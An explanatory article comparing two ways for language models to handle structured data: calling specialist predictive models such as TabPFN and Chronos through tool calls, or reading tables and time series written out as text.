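# Language models that call specialist predictive models, and the limits of giving them structured data as text

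## Language models, specialist models and tool calls

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting how a passage continues. Much of the data people want predictions from is structured data rather than text. Examples include a bank's table of borrowers, a shop's daily sales and the chain of amino acids in a protein. The meaning of each item in structured data depends on its place in a fixed arrangement. The number 40 means something different in a column of ages than in a column of debts, and a sales figure means little without its date.

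A language model can handle structured data in two ways. In the first, software writes the data out as text, a step known as serialisation, and the language model predicts the answer itself. In the second, known as delegation, the language model passes the job to a specialist model, a predictive model that takes one kind of structured data in its native format and has no language interface. The language model is then called the orchestrator, because it decides which specialist to call, what settings to use and what to do with the result. Which way works better depends a good deal on how the two kinds of model take in data.

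### Tokens, the context window and in-context learning

Before a language model processes a passage, software splits the text into tokens (common words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and short runs of digits) and replaces each token with its integer from a fixed list. The model therefore usually receives a number such as 1284.50 as several tokens rather than as a single quantity. It then computes a probability for every token on the list, based on the sequence so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the process.

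The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once, counting instructions, documents, earlier conversation and the model's own output. Widely used models have context windows of a few hundred thousand tokens to a million or more.

A language model can predict new cases from examples within that window, without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). This is called in-context learning. For example, given ten film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" and an unmarked eleventh, the model will usually mark the eleventh sensibly. *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026) describes how Google applied in-context learning to tables, using a table's known rows as the examples.

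### What it means to predict from a table

Suppose a phone company has these five customers on file and wants to know whether the last one will cancel.

| Months as customer | Monthly fee ($) | Support calls | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 5 | yes |
| 40 | 45 | 0 | no |
| 8 | 65 | 4 | yes |
| 26 | 50 | 1 | no |
| 30 | 60 | 4 | ? |

Some questions about this table can be answered with a lookup or a sum. The customer of 40 months pays $45, and the five fees total $290. But no cell holds the answer to whether the fifth customer will cancel, and no formula over the cells is sure to give it. The only evidence is the pattern in the four labelled rows, those where the value of the target column is known.

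Even here the pattern is ambiguous, because three different rules fit all four labelled rows: "customers who call support more than twice cancel", "customers who pay over $55 cancel" and "customers of less than a year cancel". The first two rules predict that the fifth customer will cancel, but the third predicts the opposite. A useful answer is therefore a probability, and a good method weighs the competing patterns well. Real tables may have thousands of rows and dozens of columns, too many for anyone to spot the candidate rules by eye.

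### Boosted trees: a new model for every table

For about two decades the usual tool for this job has been the gradient-boosted decision tree, in packages such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. A decision tree is a short series of yes/no questions about a row ("more than two support calls?") that ends in a number. Boosting builds a model by adding many such trees together. The fitting program starts from a crude guess, here a 50 per cent chance of cancelling for everyone, and measures the error for each labelled customer. It then builds a small tree that predicts those errors and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the guess. It repeats these steps for several hundred rounds. The "gradient" is the error signal, which is the slope of the loss function that the program reduces.

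Such a model learns only from the table it is trained on, so each new table needs a new model trained from scratch. An analyst also has to choose the number of trees, their depth and the size of each correction, usually by trying many combinations. Kong and Das consider this tuning, and the hand-crafting of extra columns, the main drawback of the method.

### Tabular foundation models: one model for many tables

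Developers pretrain a tabular foundation model once on a very large number of tables, and it then predicts on a new table by in-context learning. TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, introduced the approach. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, brought it to a wide scientific readership.

The training tables are mostly artificial, because companies seldom release the tables they work with and a generator can produce as many as are needed. Google used hundreds of millions for its model TabFM, according to Kong and Das. The generator draws random networks of causes and effects, which differ widely in shape. Each node in a network is a noisy random function of the nodes that feed into it. The generator uses some nodes as the table's columns and one as the target. One network might contain a node,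 left out of the table, that behaves like a customer's dissatisfaction and drives both support calls and cancellations. The generator hides the target in some rows, and the model is trained to assign high probability to the hidden values.

Angebault, Atienza and colleagues (2026), in *Seldon TFM family*, set out why this training carries over to real tables. Write D for the labelled rows, x for the new row, y for its unknown target, and φ for a process that could have generated the table. The ideal prediction is

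p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

The integral averages the predictions for the new row from every process the generator could produce, giving more weight to processes that fit the labelled rows. Nobody can compute it for a realistic family of processes. But training a network to minimise the average of −log q(y | x, D) over generated tables, where q is the probability it outputs, pushes its output towards the same answer. For the phone company, this means weighting the three rival rules, along with countless others, by how plausible each is given four customers. Angebault and colleagues also state that the method works on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those from the generator.

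Prior Labs describes the steps inside a recent version in *TabPFN-3* (2026). The labelled and unlabelled rows go in together.

1. The network turns each cell into a vector, with the column's other values taken into account, so that 4 support calls registers as high or low for this particular table. In labelled rows the vector also carries the label.
2. It combines the cells of each row into one vector per row.
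3. It compares rows with one another by attention, the operation with which a transformer network weighs parts of its input against each other. Unlabelled rows draw on labelled rows only.
4. It outputs class probabilities through a weighted vote. The similarity between the new row and each labelled row becomes a weight, the weights sum to one, and the probability of a class is the total weight behind it.

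If the four labelled customers received illustrative weights of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20, the two who cancelled would contribute 0.30 and 0.35, so the fifth customer's probability of cancelling would be 0.65. The network's own weights do not change. In practice, the software makes several passes with the columns shuffled and rescaled, and averages the results.

The developer thus does most of the computing. Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026) report in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* that training a single checkpoint of their largest model took about 11,600 GPU-hours. Users can then apply the model to any number of tables.

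### Series, proteins and graphs

Other specialist models apply the same approach to data arranged in other ways. Chronos, a family of models from Amazon, forecasts time series. Given the phone company's monthly cancellation counts for the past three years, Chronos would return a range of likely values for each coming month, without being fitted to that series. The original 2024 version rescales the numbers, sorts each into one of about four thousand bins, and predicts the next bin much as a language model predicts the next token. Chronos-2 instead processes the series in segments, outputs the forecast's quantiles directly, and can use related series such as prices.

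Protein models such as ESM-2 learn by predicting hidden amino acids in a sequence. Researchers use the resulting representations to predict a protein's structure or the effect of a mutation. Graph neural networks take items and the links between them, such as atoms and bonds, and repeatedly update each item's vector using those of its neighbours.

### How large a table, and how good a prediction

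For a long time, the main objection to tabular foundation models was that they could handle only small datasets. The first TabPFN handled up to 1,000 rows, and *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) raised the recommended maximum to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. The 2026 figures are much higher, although they do not all measure the same thing.

| Model | Rows | Columns | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (May) | 1,000,000 / 100,000 / 1,000 | 200 / 2,000 / 20,000 | tested combinations |
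| TabPFN-3.5 (September) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | recommended maximum |
| TabFM (June) | 16,384 | 100 | largest tables in pretraining |
| Kumo Tabular (autumn) | 60,000 | 100 | largest tables in pretraining |

The figures for TabPFN-3.5 come from *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), and Prior Labs' *Changelog* lists a maximum of 20,000 columns for the release. Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues note in *TabFM* (2026) that the model can take wider tables than those it was trained on. Qu and colleagues ran Kumo Tabular on one GPU with tables of up to 150 million cells, also well beyond its training sizes. TabPFN-3 can distinguish at most 160 classes.

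Accuracy is usually measured on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets that ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating. A lead of 400 points corresponds to about ten wins for each loss, and an untuned random forest, an older tree method, is set at 1,000. Angebault and colleagues report that on the leaderboard of 16 November 2026, a new checkpoint of LimiX-2, a model developed with Tsinghua University, scored about 1,998 and Kumo Tabular about 1,971. A 27-point lead corresponds to winning 54 per cent of the time. The order at the top is not settled. Google, Prior Labs and NVIDIA each reported ranking first on TabArena in the autumn of 2026, but they faced different rivals, and Google and Prior Labs used extra computation or processing around the base model.

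The distance to boosted trees is a firmer result. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, print a full table of 99 methods from late October:

| Method | Elo on TabArena |
|---|---|
| Kumo Tabular, untuned | 1,957 |
| TabPFN-3.5, untuned | 1,859 |
| TabFM, untuned | 1,781 |
| TabPFN-3, untuned | 1,626 |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | 1,411 |
| CatBoost, tuned and combined | 1,400 |
| XGBoost, tuned and combined | 1,359 |
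| XGBoost, untuned | 1,209 |

"Combined" means the entry averages several tuned versions. By these ratings, TabPFN-3.5 would beat the best boosted-tree entry in about 93 per cent of comparisons.

Companies promoting their own models publish most of these numbers, so academic comparisons are especially useful. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults and 27 methods on 7 datasets of the resulting losses. TabPFN-3 and the open model TabICLv2 performed best on average without any tuning, and their advantage was largest where data were scarce or defaults rare. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) found that foundation models were the strongest family across 94 biomedical datasets, but trees and tuned neural networks often did better when time or computing power was limited. In *Tabular Foundation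 Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026), TabFM forecast changes in company earnings more accurately than several tree models and a fine-tuned language model, but some of the tree models were faster. The lead of tabular foundation models also shrinks on certain kinds of table, such as those where the rows to predict come from a later period than the labelled rows.

### One tool call, step by step

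A language model outputs only tokens, so it cannot run TabPFN by itself. Instead, it outputs a tool call, a structured message containing the name of an outside program and its arguments. Other software then acts on the message.

In the phone company's case, a developer first places a description of the tool in the context window. It gives a name, `predict_table`, a sentence on what the tool does ("predicts missing values in one column from the rows where the value is known"), and a list of the arguments it needs with the type of each. This text is all the language model has to go on in deciding whether the tool suits the request. When an employee asks whether the fifth customer is likely to leave, the model may write, in place of an ordinary reply:

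```
{"tool": "predict_table",
 "arguments": {"file": "customers.csv",
               "target": "Cancelled",
               "task": "classification"}}
```

The surrounding software recognises the format, pauses the language model and starts the program. The program opens the file, separates the four labelled rows from the unlabelled one, and passes both to the specialist model. Many tabular models use the same two commands, `fit` to supply the labelled rows and `predict` to return the answers. With XGBoost, `fit` builds the trees, while with a tabular foundation model it only stores or preprocesses the context. The specialist model can also run inside a database. Kong and Das describe how one SQL command runs TabFM in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

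The program writes the result as text, such as `row 5: yes 0.65, no 0.35`, and the software adds this to the context window. The language model then resumes and writes a reply based on the employee's question, the result and anything else in the window.

The table never had to enter the language model's context window. A million rows of 200 columns make 200 million cells, which even at one token per cell is far beyond any context window in common use, while the call above takes a few dozen tokens. The specialist model receives the contents of the file but none of the conversation. If the language model had named "Support calls" as the target by mistake, the program could have returned well-formed predictions for the wrong column.

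Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), developers had to write a separate connection between each application and each tool. MCP, an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, replaces these connections with a common format. It specifies how an application requests a list of a server's tools, how the server describes each tool and its arguments, how the application sends a call, and how the server returns results and errors. A laboratory that wraps its forecasting model in an MCP server can offer it to any application that supports the standard, whichever language model the application uses. The language model still chooses which tool to call, and the protocol does not test whether the prediction is any good.

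## The case for calling a specialist model

People who favour delegation want a language model to interpret the request, a model built for the data to make the prediction, and the language model to explain the result. This position developed in 2022 and 2023, when tabular foundation models were still limited to small tables. The first examples of delegation used calculators and image models.

### From a trained router to a prompted controller

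Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022), in *MRKL Systems*, traced the errors of language models to their lack of access to current or private information, such as today's exchange rate or a company's client list, and to neural networks being a poor fit for some kinds of calculation. Fine-tuning, or further training on one task, helped with that task but made the model less versatile. Training on a hundred tasks together kept more of the versatility, but adding another task meant retraining on the entire set.

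MRKL (pronounced "miracle") is a design that AI21 Labs built as a system named Jurassic-X. A router sends each request to one of several modules, called experts. Some experts are neural networks and others are ordinary programs, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database query. The router can pass one expert's output to another, and a request that fits no expert goes to a general language model. Because the experts are separate, developers can add one without making the others worse, and only the router needs retraining. Users can also see that a figure came from the calculator, for example, which partly explains the answer.

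For a language model, the hard part of using a calculator is working out what to enter. A calculator needs exact numbers and an operation, but a person may write "I lost one ball". Karpas and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to extract the numbers and the operation from simple questions and pass them to a calculator. After training on single-digit problems only, the system scored 100 per cent on additions of up to nine digits. GPT-3, without a calculator, had scored 80 per cent on three-digit additions and 9 per cent on five-digit ones. But when the system was trained on questions with numerals ("58 plus 12") and tested on questions with the numbers spelled out, its accuracy fell to 16 per cent. The calculator made no mistakes, so every wrong answer came from a wrong call. Training on spelled-out numbers instead raised accuracy to about 99 per cent on both forms.

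*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) replaced the trained router with ChatGPT. Its experts were models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models with descriptions of what they do. In one demonstration, a user supplies a photograph of a person and asks for a new picture that follows a short text and keeps the person's pose, and for a spoken description of the new picture. The system handles the request in four stages.

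1. Task planning. ChatGPT turns the request into a list of tasks. Each entry gives the type of task, its number, the numbers of any tasks it depends on, and its arguments. This request becomes six tasks: pose detection, image generation from a pose and a text, object detection, image classification, image captioning and text-to-speech.
2. Model selection. For each task, software keeps the models of the right type, ranks them by number of downloads and puts the descriptions of the top few into the prompt. ChatGPT replies with the name of one model and a reason for the choice.
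3. Task execution. The software runs the chosen models, in parallel where it can. Image generation has to wait for pose detection.
4. Response generation. ChatGPT receives the plan, the list of chosen models and their results, and writes the reply. The results arrive in structured form, for example as boxes around detected objects with a probability for each.

ChatGPT writes the plan before the pose image exists, so it puts a placeholder where the file name would go. The placeholder contains the number of the task that will produce the image, and the software later replaces it with the real file. ChatGPT can therefore direct data from one model to another without receiving the data itself.

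A developer can add a model to HuggingGPT by supplying a description, without retraining anything. But every description takes up room in the context window, so the software shortlists models by number of downloads, a crude measure of quality. Later systems search more carefully. ToolUniverse, described in the Kempner Institute's *From Models to Scientists*, covers hundreds of scientific tools. One of its components finds candidate tools by keyword, by similarity of meaning and with the help of a language model, and another validates the query before running the tool.

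The language models of early 2023 could not process images or sound, so sending these to other models was easy to justify. Sending a table to another model is harder to justify, because software can always write the table out as text, and a language model will then produce some answer.

### Eywa and the four parts of a handover

Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) give a fuller argument for delegating structured data, including data that a language model could read, in *Heterogeneous Scientific Foundation Model Collaboration*. Their system, Eywa, joins a language model to a specialist model, either Chronos or TabPFN in their tests. They argue that each needs the other. Chronos can forecast a series, but it cannot read a request, find the series in it, work out how many steps ahead to forecast, or format the answer as the user asked.

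Write s for the state, meaning everything in the language model's context so far, A for the language model, F for the specialist and x for the structured data. At each step a control policy C looks at the state and returns one of two values, invoke or skip. If it returns skip, the language model carries on alone and produces z = A(s). If it returns invoke, the system runs the chain

u = φ(s),  o = F(x, u),  z = ψ(o)

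Here φ is the query compiler, which turns the state s into settings u for the specialist. The specialist applies u to the data and produces an output o, which the response adapter ψ turns into text z. In both cases z joins the context, giving a new state s′ = s ∪ {z}, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the phone company's employee asks whether the fifth customer is likely to leave.

| Part | Formula | The phone company's case |
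|---|---|---|
| Control policy | C(s) = invoke | no cell holds the answer, so the request needs a prediction |
| Query compiler | u = φ(s) | file `customers.csv`, target `Cancelled`, classification, return probabilities |
| Specialist | o = F(x, u) | the array [0.65, 0.35] |
| Response adapter | z = ψ(o) | the text `row 5: yes 0.65, no 0.35` |

On the next cycle, the state contains the prediction. The control policy returns skip, and the language model writes that the customer is more likely than not to cancel. If the employee had asked for the total of the five monthly fees, skip would have been sensible from the start, since the language model can add five small numbers.

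In practice, only the specialist, F, is a separate network. The control policy is the language model's own reasoning unless a developer specifies another rule, and the query compiler is the same model writing a tool call. The response adapter can be a few lines of formatting code. Li and colleagues contrast Eywa with systems that treat specialists as "passive callable tools", yet their implementation uses ordinary MCP calls. Each specialist runs behind an MCP server, which fetches the data from storage, applies the model and returns structured output. The formulas help by clearly separating the points where a handover can fail. The system may call the specialist when it should skip it, the settings may be wrong, the specialist may predict badly, or the final reply may misreport a good prediction.

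The skip option is also part of the theoretical argument. A system that always skips behaves like the language model alone, so the best possible combined system cannot be worse than the best language model. Li and colleagues prove that it is strictly better, assuming the specialist predicts more accurately than any language model reading the same data as text.

### Passing the data by reference

In the chain above, the query compiler takes only s, and the data x appears only inside F. Similarly, the earlier `predict_table` call included a file's name but kept its rows out of the context window. Programmers call this passing by reference, because the caller sends a name that the receiver uses to find the data, instead of the data itself.

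Prior Labs' *Tool Use*, the documentation for the company's MCP server, offers both routes. In the inline version, the language model writes the whole table into the call as arrays:

```
{"tool": "fit_and_predict_inline",
 "arguments": {"X_train": [[3, 70, 5], [40, 45, 0],
                           [8, 65, 4], [26, 50, 1]],
               "y_train": ["yes", "no", "yes", "no"],
               "X_test": [[30, 60, 4]],
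               "task_type": "classification",
               "output_type": "probas"}}
```

This works well for five customers. With 10,000 customers and the same four columns, the language model would have to read about 40,000 values and then write them all out again token by token, with a chance of error at each token. The labels also have to be in the same order as the rows, because the server matches them only by position.

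To pass the table by reference, the agent first calls `upload_dataset` twice, once for the labelled rows and once for the rows to predict. Each call returns a dataset identifier and a web address that stays valid for 60 minutes. A program in the agent's sandbox, a closed environment for running code, sends the file straight to that address. The language model then writes a call of a few lines, whatever the size of the table:

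```
{"tool": "fit_and_predict_from_dataset",
 "arguments": {"train_dataset_id": "labelled-customers",
               "test_dataset_id": "new-customers",
               "target_column": "Cancelled",
               "task_type": "classification",
               "output_type": "probas"}}
```

The server returns a link to the full set of predictions, a preview of at most 50 of them, and summary figures such as the number of rows in each predicted class and the mean, lowest and highest confidence. It also returns an identifier for the fitted model, so a later call can score new customers without sending the labelled rows again.

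Prior Labs recommends uploading for most work, but some applications that support MCP cannot upload because they have no sandbox or no outgoing network access. *TabICL MCP Server*, the documentation of an independent server for the open model TabICL, describes a similar problem in ChatGPT, which often cannot pass on a file attached to the chat. Users can instead upload the file on the server's web page and paste the resulting identifier into the chat. The server accepts about 10,000 rows as pasted text and about 50,000 from a file or web address.

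A language model can't detect errors in rows that are kept out of its context. If a column of fees switches from dollars to cents halfway down, a preview of predictions and a mean confidence will not show it. An orchestrator that passes data by reference needs some other way to check the data, such as sample rows or a short program that summarises each column.

KumoRFM, a specialist model from Kumo, extends the approach to databases of several linked tables. The phone company probably keeps customers in one table, payments in another and support calls in a third. To use TabPFN, someone must first combine these into a single table, for instance by counting each customer's calls. Counting discards the dates of the calls unless other columns preserve them. KumoRFM instead represents the database as a graph, with links between related rows and timestamps on events.

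The orchestrator must do more here than name a target column. It calls one tool to find the files and another to see their columns and a few sample rows. It then specifies which columns link the tables and which hold dates, and has the server build the graph. Finally, it uses Kumo's own query language to request a prediction, such as which customers will leave in the next 30 days. It can look up the language's documentation with another tool. An `evaluate` tool tests predictions on past cases with known outcomes. Most of the data stays out of the context, but the settings u now include a description of the database and a query, and a mistake in either can go unnoticed as easily as a wrong target column.

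Li and colleagues also have their server fetch data by identifier. But the general prompt template in their tests has a slot for the input data, so the language model apparently received the rows as text too. Their measurements therefore do not show how much passing by reference would save on a large table.

### A fixed pair, a team or a planner

Someone also has to choose which specialist model to pair with which language model. Eywa's three versions differ in how much of that choice they leave to the system.

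EywaAgent pairs one language model with one specialist model. The language model can call the specialist or skip it, but cannot pick another. In the tests, Li and colleagues assigned Chronos or TabPFN to each task by hand, so the results show the value of having the right specialist without accounting for the risk of choosing the wrong one.

EywaMAS starts with an existing team of language-model agents and replaces some of them with agents that are each paired with a specialist model. At the phone company, an agent with Chronos might forecast monthly cancellations while an agent with TabPFN scores individual customers and a third, with no specialist, reads complaint letters. The agents exchange messages in text, so one agent's forecast can inform the others. By default, they debate their answers. Here too, people fixed the team and assigned the specialists in advance. A team can also use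 a single specialist. Kumo suggests pairing an agent that first checks whether the data can support a prediction with a second agent that makes it, both using the same server.

EywaOrchestra adds a planner, another language model, which reads the task and a list of available models and returns a configuration. The configuration specifies whether to use one agent or several, which language model each should run on, which specialist to attach and how the agents should communicate. Given a table of Miami house prices with some prices missing, the planner judged a team unnecessary and chose a single agent with the small language model GPT-5 nano and TabPFN.

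The argument for a planner is that no single configuration suits every task. Let r(c; q, x) be the expected error of configuration c on a task with instruction q and data x. Then

E[ min over c of r(c; q, x) ] ≤ min over c of E[ r(c; q, x) ]

The left side is the error when each task is handled by the best configuration for it, and the right side is the error of the best single configuration for all tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are tables and half are time series, and a system with TabPFN has an error of 0.1 on tables and 0.4 on time series, while a system with Chronos has the reverse. Using either system for every task gives an average error of 0.25, while always choosing the better system for each task gives 0.1.

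The inequality holds only if the planner always picks the right system. In this example, a planner that picked the wrong system half the time would average 0.25, no better than never choosing, and one that erred more often would do worse. How far a real planner falls short has to be measured by experiment.

### The reasons for delegating

Supporters give five main reasons for calling a specialist model: it is more accurate, needs fewer tokens, handles larger datasets, outputs numerical probabilities, and can be tested or replaced on its own.

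The main argument for calling a specialist is accuracy. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a task in which the system had to forecast the next ten values of the NASDAQ stock index from 50 rescaled ones. GPT-5 nano alone repeated the last value ten times and scored 0.605 out of 1. The same model with Chronos scored 0.701. This is one selected example, and repeating the last value is a respectable forecast for stock prices, so the gap is weak evidence about other series. TabArena's rankings do not show whether specialists beat language models, because they compare specialists with other methods built for tables. That requires a direct comparison in which a language model reads the same labelled rows that the specialist receives. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) observes that research on tabular foundation models had assumed that general language models were unsuitable,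 and sets out to explain why. Even if the specialist is clearly more accurate, users benefit only if the orchestrator makes the right call and passes on the answer unchanged.

Delegating to a specialist model can save tokens. When a language model handles the data itself, its token use grows with the length of the data and of its reasoning about them. Li and colleagues calculate that when it delegates, it uses tokens only for the call and the returned text. They treat that text as short, which is true of one forecast or a handful of rows. Predictions for 100,000 customers would fill 100,000 lines, so delegating would then save tokens only if the tool returned a link and a preview, as the TabPFN server does. In Li and colleagues' tests, delegating reduced average use by about 30 per cent, from 4,469 tokens per task to 3,137. The prompts apparently contained the data in both conditions, so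 most of that saving probably came from shorter reasoning and fewer repeated attempts.

Calling a specialist model also allows larger datasets, because the data no longer has to fit in the language model's context window. The specialist and its server still limit the size, and the server's limit can be lower than the specialist's own limit because whoever runs the server pays for the memory. The value of the extra rows depends on how much they improve the specialist's predictions and on how well the language model would do with a sample small enough for it to read.

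Specialists also produce probabilities as numbers, so a company can rank its customers by risk or set a threshold for offering a discount. A language model can write "65 per cent" too, but that figure is generated text, and only comparing such figures with real outcomes can show whether they are reliable. The orchestrator has to request the specialist's probabilities. For classification, the TabPFN server by default returns only class labels, with overall confidence figures in the summary, so a call that omitted the `output_type` setting would return "yes" instead of 0.65. Eywa's tests don't show whether access to probabilities helps, because Li and colleagues scored classification by the share of correct labels and forecasts by the error of a single predicted value.

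A developer can replace a specialist model with a better one by changing the program behind the tool, without retraining the language model or rewriting its instructions. Karpas and colleagues claimed this advantage for separate experts. For example, an older copy of Prior Labs' documentation lists TabPFN-2.5 as the model behind `fit_and_predict_from_dataset`, while the newer copy lists the same required arguments but no model version. Licences can limit the choice of model. Prior Labs releases the weights of TabPFN-3.5 for non-commercial use only, so a business that wants to run its own copy needs different licence terms or another model.

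A developer can also test a separate specialist before connecting it to anything. The KumoRFM and TabICL servers let the orchestrator run such a test during a conversation, by hiding known outcomes and comparing them with the predictions. The phone company could use this test to find out how well its data predicts cancellations before anyone acts on a figure of 0.65. But good results for each part do not guarantee a good system. Shen and colleagues had people assess HuggingGPT on 130 requests. GPT-3.5 passed the planning stage 91 per cent of the time and the model-selection stage 94 per cent, but the system fully resolved only 63 per cent of the requests.

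## The case for giving the data as text

When a language model delegates a prediction to a specialist model, much of what the language model has learned goes unused. The phone company's specialist, for example, gets no information about why people leave phone companies. People who favour giving the data as text want the language model to make the prediction itself, so that its knowledge of customers, fees and complaints can affect the answer. This also removes the risks of handing the task to another model.

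Some studies only prompt general language models, and their results bear on whether knowledge from ordinary text improves predictions. Other studies train models on serialised data to predict outcomes. These are evidence about whether text is a workable format, which it could be even for a network that had never processed any English.

### One customer in three formats

Software could write out the phone company's fifth customer as comma-separated values (CSV):

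```
months_as_customer,monthly_fee_usd,support_calls,cancelled
30,60,4,?
```

It could also use JSON, a format in which programs exchange data:

```
{"months_as_customer": 30, "monthly_fee_usd": 60,
 "support_calls": 4, "cancelled": null}
```

Or it could write a sentence:

```
The customer joined 30 months ago, pays $60 a month and has
called support 4 times. Will this customer cancel? Yes or no?
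```

CSV is the shortest format for a large table because the column names appear only once. But it links values to names by position alone, and the header may be thousands of tokens away from the row. JSON repeats the name beside every value, distinguishes numbers from text and missing values, and can hold lists inside a record, such as the date and subject of each support call, but it needs many more tokens than CSV. A sentence resembles the text language models train on, and it can add units and context. However, it doesn't mark data types, and a program can't reliably turn it back into a table.

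The choice of text format matters less than one might expect. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022) tested several ways of writing a row. With no labelled examples, short sentences like "The age is 42" worked better than a plain list of names and values, but the difference vanished once the model had eight examples. Having another language model write the sentences made predictions worse, partly because it left out some values and added remarks such as "this car is a good choice". *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) compared lists, Markdown tables and HTML tables on newer models, and found that the format made less difference than including the real column names and a description of the task. Neither comparison covered CSV or JSON.

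### What column names add

A purely numerical model does not use column names. Erol, Pezzoli and Kelahmet (2026), in *Data Language Models*, point out that TabPFN produces the same internal representation for a column named `patient_glucose` as for one named `feature_3`. This is deliberate, since it lets one model work on any table. Category labels also lose their meaning, because "Master's degree" and "doctorate" become arbitrary codes.

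The phone company's column names help in weighing the three rules that fit its labelled rows. Anyone who has read about the telephone business knows that repeated calls to support often come before a cancellation, and that long-standing customers are less likely to leave. In the earlier formula for the ideal prediction, the names n change how much weight each possible process φ receives:

p(y | x, D, n) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D, n) dφ

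If there are no labelled rows, D is empty and the names are the only guide to this particular table. More labelled rows narrow down which processes are plausible, so the names should matter less.

Grushina and colleagues found that column names and a task description helped a language model much more when its prompt had no labelled rows than when it had 64. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With no labelled rows and with placeholders for column names, the open language model Qwen3-14B averaged 0.596 on 24 public datasets. Real column names raised the average to 0.678, and adding a task description brought the total gain to 0.137. With 64 labelled rows, the names and description together added only 0.026.

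This argument counts only against specialist models that are purely numerical. ConTextTab, which Erol and colleagues also discuss, is a specialist tabular model that encodes column names.

### TabLLM and LIFT

TabLLM showed early on that a language model could predict from a table with very little data. Hegselmann and colleagues gave T0, an open model with 11 billion parameters, one row written as short sentences, followed by a question such as "Does this person earn more than 50000 dollars? Yes or no?" They took the probabilities that T0 assigned to "Yes" and "No" and rescaled them to sum to one. So a language model can give a numerical probability without writing out a number, as long as the user can access its token probabilities.

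With no labelled rows, T0 relied on its earlier training. When labelled rows were available, the researchers fine-tuned T0 on them rather than putting them in the prompt. The table compares T0's AUC with the original TabPFN's on five of the nine public datasets.

| Dataset | TabLLM, 0 rows | TabLLM, 16 rows | TabPFN, 16 rows | TabLLM, 256 rows | TabPFN, 256 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
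| Car ratings | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Credit risk | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Heart disease | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| California housing | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

On the income data, TabPFN needed 128 labelled rows to match the score that T0 achieved with none. Many values in the income and car datasets are plain words, such as occupations and levels of education, and both datasets concern general knowledge. TabPFN soon outperformed T0 on the housing data, where most columns are numbers. On credit risk and heart disease, T0's initial answers were little better than guesses.

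The researchers fitted a simple linear model to T0's predictions on the income data to see which features it relied on. The five features that most strongly pointed to a high income were all among the top seven in a model trained on the real outcomes, although T0 put the highest degrees in the wrong order. Attaching column names to the wrong values reduced accuracy only when there were 16 or fewer training examples. Scrambling the values reduced it more, but fine-tuning on 256 examples restored most of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning on enough rows can thus make up for misleading text, and meaningful text helps most when data are scarce. Some of T0's initial success may also come from memorization, since public datasets can appear in a language model's training text.

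LIFT, which Dinh and colleagues published the same year, was less encouraging about small datasets. According to Hegselmann and colleagues, LIFT fine-tuned GPT-3 and the open model GPT-J on serialised data to predict both categories and numbers. On two yes/no tasks, the fine-tuned GPT-3 did worse than logistic regression, a basic statistical method, with up to 250 training examples. Correct column names gave the best results on four tasks when LIFT used all the training data, but not when it used only some of the data. The two sets of experiments used different models and datasets, and LIFT included few tests with very small samples. Even so, they show that the benefit of a language model's prior knowledge varies widely between tasks.

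### LLMTime and forecasting

A time series has few names for a language model to use, but the model can continue a sequence of numbers much as it continues a sentence. LLMTime, which Nate Gruver and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this ability to forecast a series without any training on it. It divides the values by a constant, rounds them to a fixed precision and removes the decimal points. It then puts spaces between digits and commas between time steps.

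Suppose the phone company lost 812, 848 and 790 customers in three successive months. Dividing by 1,000 and keeping two decimal places gives 0.81, 0.85 and 0.79, which becomes:

```
8 1 , 8 5 , 7 9
```

Rescaling keeps the numbers short. The spaces make the tokeniser of a model such as GPT-3 treat each digit as one token, instead of splitting numbers into uneven pieces. The model continues the string, and software converts the new digits back into numbers of customers. The model chooses each token at random according to its probabilities, so repeating the process gives a range of forecasts.

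Later researchers adapted language models to time series more directly, and specialist models such as Chronos became the standard comparison. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that current evidence does not establish that language models extend numerical sequences more accurately than specialist models. They describe an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. However, the experiment did not directly test LLMTime's method. It included Time-LLM, which Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, classes as non-linguistic because it does not process the series as readable text.

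The better argument for text in forecasting is that it can include information not yet reflected in the numbers. Xu and colleagues give policy announcements, company filings and reports of disease outbreaks as examples. If a rival phone company announced a price cut yesterday, three years of monthly cancellation figures would not reflect it, but a language model could take the announcement into account.

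### Models trained on serialised data

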